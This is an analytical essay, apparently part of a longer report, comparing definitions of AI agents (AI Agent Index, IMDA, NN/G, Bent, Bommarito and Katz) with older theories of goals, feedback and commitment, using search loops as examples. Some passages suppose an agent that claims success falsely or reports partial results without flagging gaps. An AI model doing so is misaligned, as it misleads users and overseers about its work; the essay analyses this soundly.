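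Whether a system counts as an agent may not matter much for governance. Shavit and colleagues ask which practices become relevant as a system's agenticness increases, and a company can require human approval for riskier actions without settling whether the system is an agent. People who compile a list of agents do have to decide, because each product is either on the list or not.

### How the AI Agent Index draws its line

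The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, the successor to Casper and colleagues' survey of 67 systems, describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues, who compiled it, declined to choose among the existing definitions. They found 95 candidate products with the help of language models and kept 30.

A product had to pass all four of their tests of agency:

| Property | What the index asks for in practice |
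|---|---|
| Autonomy | At least level 2 on a five-level scale, where user and agent plan and carry out the work together |
| Goal complexity | At least three tool calls made autonomously, from a high-level request without step-by-step instructions |
| Interaction with the environment | Write access to a computer, and a choice of tools |
| Generality | Ability to handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks |

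The autonomy scale, which comes from earlier work by Feng and colleagues, describes the user's role at each level. The user is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5.

In principle, Staufer and colleagues define goal complexity as long-term planning in which the system breaks a goal into subgoals. Their test requires only three tool calls, which is a very weak substitute. A capped loop that searched for the same body 25 times would pass easily. But the researchers worked from public documents and demonstrations and didn't test how the products behaved, so they needed a test they could apply from the outside.

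The remaining criteria have little to do with agency. A product needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches for its name or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and suitable for general purposes. GitHub Copilot is excluded because it only does coding, while Claude Code is included because it can do general tasks by writing code. The number of systems fell from 67 to 30 because Staufer and colleagues chose to document fewer products in more depth, with 45 fields of information on each, not because there are fewer agents.

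The final list has 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. Research systems don't have their own category, even though research and information synthesis is the most widely advertised use, appearing in 12 of the 30 products. The index mostly treats research as one capability of a general product. It puts regular chat at level 1 and "deep research" at levels 3 to 5, and notes that a single product can offer both. This is a sensible answer to whether a chatbot that searches is an agent, because the level depends on how someone is using the product.

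A system that only did research would have trouble getting onto the list. All four test systems would fail because they lack write access. A chat application that also edits files would qualify, even if its research mode were no better than the self-stopping loop.

The index has more information on supervision. Once a user sends Comet a request, they can't easily intervene until it finishes. Six of the 30 products can start work after an event such as a new email, with no human involved in the task. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run autonomously do not. This independence is odd for something that acts on a person's behalf. In law, a human agent acts under the principal's control, and a principal who can't stop the agent has lost some of that control.

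According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, companies disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy. A different cutoff for autonomy could also change that fraction, even if no company published anything new.

### Singapore's definition

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes a looser approach in its guidance for organisations that want to deploy agents. It published the guidance in January 2026 and revised it in May and June. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, then describes agents as usually having "some degree of independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" over multiple steps, toward a goal that the user defines.

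IMDA names searching the web as an example of taking action, so the three loops count as agents under Singapore's definition, although the AI Agent Index would leave them out. The pipeline fits the definition poorly because it doesn't plan or decide anything. Its fixed rules alone don't disqualify it, since IMDA accepts that some software agents use deterministic rules to make decisions.

"Some degree" leaves the threshold open, but IMDA separates two things that the graded accounts tend to combine. An agent's action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to act toward a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely humans are involved. The instructions may set out a detailed procedure or let the agent use its own judgment. On IMDA's scale, human involvement ranges from approving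 every action to only observing.

This deals with the standing order better than a single scale does. The standing order can make payments, but it follows fixed instructions without using judgment. The checklist loop decides where to look and when to give up, although it can only read. An organisation can limit the standing order's permissions and review the loop's decisions without asking which is more of an agent.

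IMDA doesn't include progress assessment in its definition, but it warns in its discussion of risks that an agent may produce a plan that cannot achieve the task, or may drift from an earlier plan. IMDA still counts a system that misjudges its progress in this way as an agent, and the organisation that deploys it has to plan for such mistakes.

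## The definition that requires a system to evaluate its progress

OpenAI and Anthropic mention judging progress in the text around their definitions, and Willison's leaves it out. The Nielsen Norman Group (NN/G), a firm that researches and teaches user-experience design, made it part of its definition in 2026. NN/G's *A Concrete Definition of an AI Agent* defines an agent as a system that has a goal and pursues it by "iteratively taking actions, evaluating progress, and deciding its own next steps". NN/G wrote the article for designers. It worried that they couldn't assess a product, or decide whether to trust it, while marketing, engineering and leadership all meant different things by "agent".

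### The five components

NN/G explains its sentence piece by piece:

- **Pursues a goal.** The system works toward an end condition, which can be narrow, such as getting a failing test to pass, or open-ended, such as finding out about a company's European competitors. The goal has to shape both what the system does and how it evaluates progress.
- **Iteratively.** Each step builds on the results of earlier ones, as when a system makes several passes over an interview transcript.
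- **Taking actions.** The system searches the web, queries a database, runs a script or steers a car. NN/G separates actions from thinking and from talking to the user.
- **Evaluating progress.** The system reviews completed and remaining work, often by comparing it with a plan and a task list.
- **Deciding its own next steps.** The system works out its own path, for example by adding another software test or running a search to improve a report.

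The first component closes a gap in Willison's definition, because it excludes a loop that searches for the same public body 25 times.

NN/G left perception, adaptation and memory off the list because it thinks the items already there imply them. A system can't evaluate its progress without perceiving something, and it can't build on earlier work without keeping some record of it. If it decides its own next steps, it can in principle choose a different one when the last one fails. NN/G also feared that naming all of these would produce "a checklist that generates more disagreement than clarity".

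The definition doesn't require a language model. NN/G counts a Waymo self-driving car as an agent, although the car runs on computer-vision and planning systems. A language model on its own doesn't qualify because it is only one component of a system, as an engine is only one component of a car.

### Two axes and a test of products

NN/G plots systems on two axes to compare agents with older kinds of automation. *Capability to act* is how much a system can affect, digitally or physically. It is close to zero for a model that can only reply with text, higher for a coding agent with access to files and a terminal, and higher still for a self-driving car. *Self-direction* is whether the system or its programmer decides what happens next. A spam filter, a wire transfer and a robotic arm that repeats one motion all follow a predetermined process. In a self-determined process, the system picks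 its next action based on what has happened so far, and NN/G calls this "the boundary that defines an agent".

NN/G brings up evaluation only under self-direction, where it remarks that a spam filter can't reflect on its results and change its approach. It doesn't treat evaluation as a separate axis.

NN/G illustrates the boundary with two responses to the same request. A user asked for a tool to log in to Algolia, a dashboard that shows what people search for on a website, download the past month's most popular searches, and export the searches that had returned no results. A chatbot described the steps and left the user to carry them out. An agent opened the dashboard and found the analytics page. When its first attempt to set the date range didn't work, it tried another way. NN/G counts it as an agent because it tried to do the work, whether or not it succeeded.

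The agent did evaluate something here, since responding to the failed date change required it to treat the dates on the screen as wrong, and they were wrong only because they didn't match the month the user had asked for. But it was checking only one step. The user wanted two sets of data, and a system could set the date range correctly and still omit the second set.

When NN/G tried the same type of request on several AI products in early 2026, most of them used tools, created files and iterated on their approach. NN/G concluded that most major AI products had become agents. It didn't name the products or report how many completed the task, so the test provides evidence of what products attempt but little evidence of how well they do it. The test also doesn't directly show that the products evaluate their progress, since a product can use tools and create files without reviewing what is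 left to do.

If most products meet the definition, it won't help a buyer choose between them. NN/G accepts this and says the practical question is now "is this agent any good?"

### What counts as evaluating progress

NN/G gives three examples of evaluating progress: checking off a to-do list, updating the status of a ticket, and taking a screenshot of an unfinished interface design. Checking off an item records a judgment that it is done, so it normally involves comparing the result with the goal. A screenshot is only an observation of how the design looks at that moment, and it becomes part of a comparison when the system checks it against what the user asked for. For the 20 public bodies, taking a screenshot is like saving the page that a search returned, while checking off an item is like recording that the page names the current chair.

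NN/G's wording also varies between comparing work with a goal and checking the current state. "Reviewing completed and remaining work" requires a comparison with the goal, because nobody can tell what remains without consulting it. But when NN/G explains why it doesn't list perception separately, it describes evaluating progress as checking the state of things before deciding what to do next. Its examples are a coding agent that reads its own error logs and a Waymo car that processes lidar data (laser distance measurements). It equates the car's sensing with evaluating progress, its thinking with deciding next steps, and its acting with taking iterative actions.

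By that standard, observing counts as evaluating progress. A real Waymo also has to compare its position with the destination in order to end the ride there, but the planning system presumably makes that comparison, and NN/G classifies planning as deciding next steps. A car that sensed every pedestrian and traffic light correctly while circling the same block would be evaluating its progress on NN/G's account of sensing, even if nothing in it detected that the passenger was getting no closer to the destination.

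Neither reading of the definition requires a forecast. NN/G does expect a *useful* agent to detect errors and try other courses of action. Its example is an agent that fails to edit a PDF and builds a new one instead of giving up. Persisting this way makes sense for the PDF but not for the search for the three unpublished names, where a system needs a forecast to decide when to give up.

### What the requirement excludes

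NN/G gives three questions to ask about a product that is called an agent: whether it iterates, whether it does anything besides producing text, and whether it chooses its own next steps. None of the questions is about evaluating progress. NN/G says that a "no" to any of them means the product is just a language model, which can't be quite right, because a spam filter doesn't choose its own next steps and isn't a language model. The questions are clearly a rough guide, so the lack of one about evaluation doesn't prove that NN/G considers it optional. Still, they are the part of the article that a buyer is most likely to use when meeting with a vendor.

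NN/G also holds that a system can do everything in the definition badly and still be an agent. It may misunderstand its goals, crash on errors or need constant help, but it is still an agent, just as a car with a dead battery is still a car. This sensibly separates what a system is from how well it works. However, it is hard to tell a system that evaluates its progress badly from one that doesn't evaluate it at all.

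The car comparison helps a little, because a car with a dead battery still has an engine that shows what it is meant to do. Similarly, the checklist loop has a visible part for evaluating progress, its record of missing names, which is still there when an entry is wrong. The capped loop and the self-stopping loop have no such part. If they evaluate progress at all, the model that chooses the searches must do it somewhere in its reasoning.

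The definition could therefore require only that the model be *able* to evaluate progress. This would exclude none of the loops, because all the test systems use the same model. It could instead require the model to actually evaluate progress, and NN/G's remark that "the behavior pattern" matters more than the technology suggests this reading. But then somebody would have to read the trace to check, and the self-stopping loop might be an agent on one request and not on the next. Requiring a dedicated part like the checklist would be easy to verify, but it would probably exclude many ordinary coding agents that NN/G plainly means to include.

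It is hard to think of a system that only the progress requirement excludes, but one candidate is a searcher that drifts off its task. Suppose it finds the chair of the first body, notices that she also sits on a museum's board, looks up the museum, and follows a link to its former director. The system chooses every step itself, based on the last result, but after 25 searches it has only one of the 20 names. It has acted, iterated and decided its own next steps without ever reviewing what remained. A program that picked its searches at random would also fail the self-direction requirement, because it wouldn't be deciding on the basis of what had happened so far.

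The drifting searcher fails the definition if evaluating progress means comparing it with the goal, but passes if observation is enough. It also satisfies NN/G's three questions, and a vendor could say that the system does evaluate its progress, but badly.

The best defence of NN/G is that choosing a next step in light of results already involves some evaluation. When a search returns last year's chair and the model tries the annual report instead, it has treated the first result as inadequate for some purpose. A coding agent that reads an error message and tries another fix is likewise responding to a test that hasn't passed yet. On this view, the third question covers evaluation, which NN/G could have left implicit along with perception and memory.

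This defence works for individual steps, but less well for the review of remaining work that NN/G describes. The self-stopping loop could reword its query for each of the first 14 bodies until it found a name, responding sensibly to every result, and then write its answer without having tried the last six. Each choice would have involved some evaluation, but the loop would not have kept track of which bodies remained.

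A model can choose writing the answer as its next step without having judged that the work is finished. It might start writing because the transcript has grown long, or because answers in its training usually came after about that many searches. The harness receives the same message whether or not the model made that judgment. "Evaluating progress" adds something to the definition only if it covers the whole task as well as the last step, and NN/G's examples don't consistently require that.

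### Bent's three minimum requirements

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) tries to set a firmer minimum for what counts as an agent. The paper starts with the problem that researchers use the word for very different systems. Two papers at the same AI conference had "agents" in their titles, but one was about language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other was about programs trained by trial and error to play games such as hide and seek. Bent also complains that several test suites for agents never fully define the term, which makes their results hard to compare.

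Bent requires three things of any agent:

- **Measurable environmental impact.** Its actions must "meaningfully and persistently" alter its environment, in ways that an outside observer or another part of the system can detect.
- **Goal-directed behaviour.** It must plan and carry out several steps toward an objective, and adapt to its environment as it goes. A system that only reacts to its immediate context fails.
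- **State awareness.** It must keep and update some representation of its environment, which has to influence its decisions and persist between interactions.

A system that passes can then be rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on five scales: environmental interaction, complexity of goals, temporal coherence (consistency over time), learning, and autonomy. Bent thus combines a yes-or-no test with the graded approach of Shavit and colleagues, and takes several of the scales from them.

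None of the requirements mentions progress, but a system needs to do more than observe to meet them all. Bent's robot vacuum cleaner stores a map, a history of where it has cleaned and the location of its charger. Russell and Norvig's two-square vacuum cleaner stores nothing, so it would fail the state awareness requirement. Bent's robot could compare its current state with its goal by subtracting the cleaned area from the map, but Bent doesn't say that it must. Judging progress requires that comparison, as well as a goal and a record of the current state.

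Bent applies the requirements a little unevenly. Bent rules out static expert systems (older programs that apply rules written by specialists) partly because they don't learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and Bent counts the robot vacuum as an agent even though it can't improve with experience. The ratings are also qualitative, so two careful people could disagree about where a system falls, and Bent calls for further work on quantitative measures.

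### Six properties, ending with termination

Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz proposed six properties in a November 2025 primer on agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) built them into a tool that helps organisations rate the risks of their AI systems.

| Level | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal agency | Goal | Pursues a defined objective |
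| Minimal agency | Perception | Receives information from its environment |
| Minimal agency | Action | Can affect its environment |
| Agentic system | Iteration | Repeats a cycle of perceiving and acting |
| Agentic system | Adaptation | Changes its behaviour in response to feedback |
| Agentic system | Termination | Has defined stopping conditions |

A system needs the first three properties for minimal agency and all six to count as an agentic system.

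The termination property requires only that stopping conditions exist. A system would have to judge its progress to stop at the right moment, but it can meet this requirement without doing so. A limit of 25 calls is a well-defined stopping condition, as it was for Willison.

Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz also wrote a book for lawyers and businesspeople. Molander's *Chicago-Kent Professor Daniel Martin Katz Co-Authors New Book* describes it as covering what agents are and how to design and govern them. The design chapter, *How to Design an AI Agent*, treats termination conditions as one of the "safety layers" that professional use requires, and contrasts a reliable tool with a "runaway process". A counter may prevent a runaway process better than the model's own judgment, because the model can wrongly judge that one more search will help, and the counter will stop it at 25 regardless.

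Requiring termination departs from older usage. Bent cites a 1999 textbook by Gerhard Weiss in which an agent's interaction with its environment is usually ongoing and never ends. A thermostat fits that description. It has a goal, perceives, acts, repeats the cycle and responds to feedback, and it compares the room's temperature with its target every time it acts. But it never finishes, so it would have minimal agency without being an agentic system. Termination is the only one of the six properties it lacks, and a simple timer would supply it.

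### Verdicts on the four test systems

The table applies the three accounts to the search for 20 chairs. NN/G's definition has two columns because the result depends on what evaluating progress means.

| System | NN/G's definition, if observation is enough | NN/G's definition, if it needs goal comparison | Three minimum requirements | Six properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Minimal agency |
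| Capped loop | Agent | Depends on the trace | Not an agent | Agentic system |
| Self-stopping loop | Agent | Depends on the trace | Not an agent | Agentic system |
| Checklist loop | Agent | Agent | Not an agent | Agentic system |

The pipeline fails NN/G's definition on self-direction, whatever it does about progress.

Bent would probably reject all four systems because searching public websites doesn't persistently change them. NN/G, by contrast, lists searching the web as its first example of an action. It is a little strange that Bent's requirements count a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent but exclude a system that keeps an accurate record of what it has yet to find.

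If each system saved its findings in a shared spreadsheet, all four would have a lasting and measurable effect, and the checklist loop would then qualify as an agent. The other two loops probably would too, because their transcripts record the state of the search, but Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case that depends on the details of the implementation. The pipeline would still fail because it doesn't plan. The checklist loop's status would therefore depend on permission to edit a spreadsheet, which has nothing to do with judging progress.

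The six properties are a less strict test, at least as Liu and colleagues apply them. They consider action inapplicable to "knowledge assistants", which retrieve and summarise information, and grant these systems minimal agency for having a goal and perception alone. The pipeline has minimal agency on the same grounds, but no more than that, because nothing it finds changes what it does. The three loops are harder to place. They could plausibly be knowledge assistants too, but Liu and colleagues give "deep research agents" as an example of autonomous agents, which they say regularly have all six properties.

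Adaptation is also difficult to assess because Liu and colleagues describe it in two ways. Their table of the properties refers to changing behaviour "based on feedback", but their text specifies feedback from the *user*. Search results count as feedback under the table's wording, so the loops adapt whenever they reword a failed query. Under the narrower wording, all three loops would show no adaptation during the run and would drop to minimal agency, because the user who asked for the 20 names says nothing more until the report arrives.

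These classifications have no direct effect on the risk rating. Liu and colleagues calculate it from the system's level of autonomy and from scores of 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as whether its actions can be undone and how sensitive its data is. A single 3 is enough to put a system in the highest tier. They place their example decision-support tool there because it handles regulated data, even though its average score is only 1.42. None of the twelve dimensions measures how well a system judges its own progress. The closest is "temporal coupling", which rises when actions are chained together or run in continuous feedback loops. It would reflect how far the damage could spread if an agent wrongly concluded that it should keep going, but not how likely the agent was to make that mistake.

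## Earlier theories in which an agent must judge whether its goal is achieved

Between 1943 and 1991, engineers, psychologists and logicians worked out several versions of the idea that an agent must evaluate its progress. Some are more precise than any current definition. The later ones also cover when a system should decide that it can't reach its goal, which NN/G's definition leaves out.

### Purpose as correcting an error

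During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces to this work an essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The three wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific idea again. They looked only at what goes into an object and comes out of it, and ignored its inner workings.

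In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to something else. They admit that this definition is vague. Their firmer criterion is negative feedback, in which the "margin of error" between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next.

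A torpedo that steers toward its target has a purpose in this sense. A clock does not, although its designer had one, because its movement has no final condition to reach. A snake striking at a frog falls in between, because the strike has a goal but is too quick for the snake to adjust if the frog moves. The pipeline likewise has a goal but does not adjust its course along the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the snake example.

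In the search for the 20 chairs, the margin of error is the number of names still missing. In the checklist loop, this number falls from 20 to 6 after the first round and later to 3, and the model uses it to choose the next search. Negative feedback also keeps a system from overshooting its goal, a safeguard that the capped loop lacks.

A system can continually compare itself with its goal and still miss it. If a machine overcorrects each time, it swings further and further off course. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

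Some feedback behaviour is also predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, and someone throwing a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both. These predictions are only about the target, so a cat could extrapolate the mouse's path perfectly and still chase a mouse it will never catch. The 1943 account describes nothing that would make the cat stop. Similarly, a system that stopped only when the margin of error for the 20 bodies reached zero would search forever, because that margin never falls below three.

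### The hammer and the nail

In 1960 most psychologists still studied stimulus and response and ignored what happened between them. Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, wanted to use plans to explain it. The opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, starts with a person lying in bed thinking about the day ahead, perhaps listing everything there is to do.

Their basic unit of behaviour is "test-operate-test-exit", or TOTE. The unit tests whether the present state matches the desired one. If it doesn't, the unit operates on the world and tests again, and it exits once the two match. Their best-known example is hammering a nail:

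1. Test the nail. If its head is flush with the surface, exit. If it sticks up, continue.
2. Test the hammer. If it is down, lift it.
3. When the hammer is up, strike the nail.
4. Return to step 1.

Lifting and striking are small TOTE units of their own. Lifting ends when the hammer is up, and striking ends when it is down again. Only the test of the nail shows whether the job is done. The self-stopping loop that reworded its queries for 14 bodies and never tried the other six ran the small tests properly but never checked whether the whole task was finished.

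In terms of the tool loop outlined earlier, a TOTE unit is a loop whose `stop` tests the result. A carpenter's robot that always struck a nail 25 times would run a tool in a loop, but it would not be a TOTE unit. A TOTE unit also tests before acting, so it doesn't strike a nail that is already flush.

However, the basic unit stops only when its test is passed. If the nail has hit a steel plate, the head will stick up after every blow, so the hammering will continue.

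### A goal that ends in success or impossibility

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), supplied a second exit. They wanted principles that could serve as specifications for artificial agents and also roughly describe human action, and they concentrated on when an agent may drop a goal. Their central idea is the persistent goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a version that differs slightly from the one in the article. Leaving out an optional condition, it is:

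PGOAL(x, p) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), GOAL(x, ◇p) )

Here x is the agent and p is the state of affairs it wants. BEL(x, p) means that x believes p, and GOAL(x, p) means that x has p as a goal. The formula ◇p means that p will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p will be false from now on. In words, the agent believes that p is false and wants it to become true. It keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true or that p will never be true.

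Suppose p is "the report names the current chair of all 20 bodies". At the start, the checklist loop believes that p is false and has p as a goal. After 20 searches it has 14 names. It must continue because it believes neither p nor □¬p (that p will never be true). The same holds after it finds three more names. It comes to believe □¬p only when it judges the last three names unobtainable, and it may then drop the goal.

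Because p is all or nothing, the definition would allow the loop to give up too early. If the first body it tried were one of those three, it could conclude that a complete list was impossible and stop with 19 bodies untried. Twenty separate goals, p₁ to p₂₀, one for each body, would serve the user much better. The loop would then drop 14 of them as achieved after the first round, three more as achieved later, and the last three as impossible. The checklist in effect divides the goal this way, but the formula doesn't specify how to do so.

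The optional condition, which Levesque and colleagues write as q, is the agent's reason for keeping the goal. If the agent comes to believe that q is false, it may drop the goal whatever the status of p. For the checklist loop, q might be that the user still wants the names. Levesque and colleagues note that q could also cover an expiry date, which would allow for a limit like the capped loop's 25 calls. But the definition requires the agent to believe that its time is up, whereas in the capped loop the harness counts the calls and ends the run whatever the model believes.

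Both conditions for dropping a goal depend on what the agent believes, so an agent can meet them even when it is mistaken. For example, when the checklist loop ticks off a chair who stepped down in the spring, it wrongly believes that pᵢ is true, and the definition allows it to drop that goal. Levesque and colleagues intended this, since they model agents whose beliefs may be incomplete or wrong. On their account, a system can have a persistent goal even if it judges its progress badly, but not if it stops without judging its progress at all.

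*On Acting Together* also explains why an agent should report what it failed to do. Its example is a convoy in which one driver leads another who doesn't know the way home. If the follower recognises the road and pulls over to enjoy the view, the leader can't tell whether the follower has arrived or broken down. Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint commitment so that a member who privately finds the goal achieved or impossible takes on the new goal of making this known to the other. A user and a research system aren't obviously a team in this sense, but if they were, a system that reported 17 names without mentioning the other three would be making the follower's mistake.

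### Three kinds of commitment

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) compared belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents that differ in how firmly they keep their intentions. Rao and Georgeff model the future as a branching tree, so "optional ◇φ" means that φ, which the agent intends, eventually holds on at least one branch.

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | With the three unpublished names |
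|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ): it believes it has succeeded | It keeps searching until it believes it has found them |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ): or it no longer believes success is possible | It can stop when it no longer believes it can find them |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ): or success is no longer among its goals | It can also stop if the user says that 17 names are enough |

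Rao and Georgeff connect single-minded commitment to the similar idea of a persistent goal, but the formulas differ in when an agent may give up, which matters for research. An agent with a persistent goal must believe that success is impossible before it gives up, whereas a single-minded agent need only stop believing that success is possible, even if it is still undecided. After a dozen failed searches for one chair's name, an honest researcher is usually undecided, since the name could be in a document that no search engine has indexed. With a persistent goal, that researcher would have to keep searching.

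Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can drop its intention only by believing that it has succeeded, so they prove as a theorem that it will eventually believe this. If the names can't be found, the belief will be false. The theorem is about idealised agents and doesn't predict how any language model behaves, but it does identify a flaw in telling a model to continue until it finds every name while also pressing it to finish. If some names can't be found, the model is permitted to stop only by falsely claiming success.

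To prove that an agent actually achieves its goal, Rao and Georgeff add the assumption that everything it believes is true, which they concede real agents would find hard to meet. Even then, the proof doesn't depend on the agent doing anything. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, describe a similar objection to Cohen and Levesque's theory by the computer scientist Munindar Singh. He objected that an improbable goal could be bound to come true merely because the agent held it, had correct beliefs about it and never came to think it impossible. Creel and colleagues rule out endless procrastination by requiring the agent to eventually settle on an action that it expects to achieve the goal, unless it comes to believe the goal is impossible.

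Singh's second objection concerns repetition. If an agent has just done something, it can't believe that it has not just done it, so on Cohen and Levesque's definition it can't intend to do the same thing twice in a row, as hammering requires. Creel and colleagues answer that each action should aim at a particular outcome. A lumberjack intends a deeper cut with every chop, although the chops look alike. The same idea separates a useful second search from a useless one. A system that searches again for the same body should expect the new query to return something the last one didn't. In the ReAct runs that got stuck repeating themselves, the agent seems to have had no such expectation.

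Rao and Georgeff also prove a version of their result for single-minded agents that act only on their intentions. This version requires the agent to preserve its beliefs as it acts, which they think is reasonable in a world without surprises. Research systems don't always preserve their beliefs. Their grounds for believing that a name is unobtainable are the searches that failed, and a condensed transcript may no longer show which ones did.

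### How often to check

These theories specify what an agent must believe before it stops, but judging takes time that the agent could spend acting. Researchers studied this trade-off in Tileworld, a simulation in which a robot earns points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear unpredictably. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) proposed that the best way for an agent to manage its reasoning would depend largely on its environment. The experimenter could adjust both the environment and how the robot managed its reasoning.

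David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991 with a simpler version, in which the agent scored by reaching holes before they disappeared. They compared a *bold* agent, which carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, with a *cautious* agent, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and measured each agent's score as a share of the points available.

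Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent their time reconsidering plans that were still good, whereas cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because they noticed that a hole had gone or that a nearer one had opened. The results also depended on how much the agent knew and how likely its actions were to work as intended. Tileworld's designers later repeated and extended the experiments and also found that the environment made a significant difference.

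Public bodies rarely change their chairs during a search that lasts a few minutes, so one might expect the bold strategy to win here. But a research system's information changes with every result, even if the world stays still. The first search might return a page that lists all 20 chairs. Suppose that checking the record costs as much as one search. A cautious loop that checks after every search would then spend 2 units if such a page turned up at once, and 40 in the first round if it never did. A bold loop that makes all 20 searches and checks once would spend 21 either way. If the page turns up on the first search with probability π, the cautious loop is cheaper on average when

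2π + 40(1 − π) < 21,

which means when π is above one half. For a list of obscure bodies that seems unlikely, and a single check after the first round would be enough. For members of one government's cabinet, checking early would probably pay.

Real checks may take less work than this, since a model can update a list in the same reply in which it requests the next search. Agents also have no perfect rule for when to reconsider. Later theorists defined the ideal agent as one that reconsiders exactly when doing so would change its intentions, but an agent usually can't know whether it would without reconsidering.

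The pipeline is bolder than any agent in Tileworld, because a bold agent at least makes a new plan when the old one ends.

### Watching the rate of progress

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier expanded their theory of how people pursue goals to include the speed of progress, which neither the nail test nor the checklist measures. *Origins and Functions of Positive and Negative Affect* (Carver and Scheier, 1990) describes two feedback loops that run at the same time. One compares a person's present state with the goal, much as a TOTE unit does. The other monitors how fast the gap is closing and compares that rate with a standard.

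In people, the second loop produces a feeling. Progress faster than the standard feels good and brings confidence, while slower progress feels bad and brings doubt. If the doubt is strong enough, people tend to withdraw their effort. *Understanding Affect, Stress, and Well-being within a Self-Regulation Framework* (2013) applies the same idea to work, where slow progress or none causes distress. A software agent could monitor its rate of progress without feeling anything.

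Of these theories, this one is the closest to the forecast reading of progress assessment. If d names are missing and the system finds r names per search, then d/r estimates how many more searches it needs. The second loop measures r, but the forecast also assumes that r will stay the same, so it can be wrong if r changes.

Suppose the checklist loop finds 14 names in its first 20 searches, 3 in the next 10, and none in the 12 after that. The goal comparison shows three names missing after both search 30 and search 42, but the rate of finding names has changed. Over the whole run, the rate is 17/42, or about 0.4 names per search, and at that rate the loop would find the last three in seven or eight more searches. Over the last 12 searches, the rate is zero, and at that rate the loop would never find them. The overall average is too optimistic for the same reason as the earlier forecast from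 the first round, but a system that uses only its last few searches is likely to quit after a short run of bad luck.

A rate of zero is therefore evidence, but not proof, that success is impossible. This evidence is more useful to Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent, which may stop once it no longer believes it can succeed, than to an agent that must be sure of failure before it stops.

### Does this let in the thermostat?

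If comparing and correcting are enough to make something an agent, then simple devices qualify. The thermostat introduced earlier does both. *The Things We Do* gives the flush toilet as another example and compares it to the ancient water clock of Ktesibios, which needed a constant water level to keep accurate time. After a flush, the water in the tank is below its target level, so a valve lets more in until it reaches the target. The toilet also fits the test-operate-test-exit pattern, because the refill ends when the tank is full.

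Rosenblueth and colleagues would probably have accepted that a toilet meets the criterion. They held that the same analysis of behaviour applies to machines and living things, and they treated purpose as something very simple mechanisms can have. But a criterion this broad is not much help in deciding which products to call agents.

One reply is that an agent must represent its goal and be able to give it up. The first requirement excludes little, because even a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature well enough for the device to act on it, and someone can turn it to a new value. Excluding the dial would take a much richer notion of representation, such as one that requires the system to work out what a request implies, which a thermostat never has to do. For example, "Find the chairs of these 20 bodies" implies that a former chair won't do.

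The second half of Cohen and Levesque's definition is better at excluding thermostats. A thermostat with a broken heater will call for heat all winter. It has no state that corresponds to believing the goal impossible, so it fails the definition. But engineers can easily add one. Many gas boilers shut down and show a fault after several failed attempts to light, yet few people would want to call them agents for that reason.

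The boiler and the checklist loop differ in how many kinds of evidence can lead them to give up. The boiler responds to one signal that its designer chose. The loop can give up after repeated failures, after reading that a body no longer has a chair, or after learning that the body keeps the name confidential, and nobody has to list these reasons in advance. The reply therefore excludes the thermostat and the toilet and places the boiler well below any system that can reason about why it is failing. It doesn't produce a clean boundary, because the difference between the boiler and the loop, though large, is one of degree.

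### When the beliefs are hard to find

Cohen and Levesque could stipulate what their agents believed. In their logic, as in Rao and Georgeff's, an agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible, and its beliefs never contradict each other. Levesque and colleagues also assume that an agent always knows what it believes and wants. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their agents believe every logical truth, which no real system does.

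A language model has no built-in list of beliefs. Suppose the checklist loop's record marks one body as "missing", but the model writes in its reasoning that Dr Lee probably still holds the post. The final report then names Dr Lee without a caveat. The record, the reasoning and the report could each be taken as what the system believes, and they disagree. Whether the system has dropped this goal properly or abandoned it depends on which one an assessor chooses.

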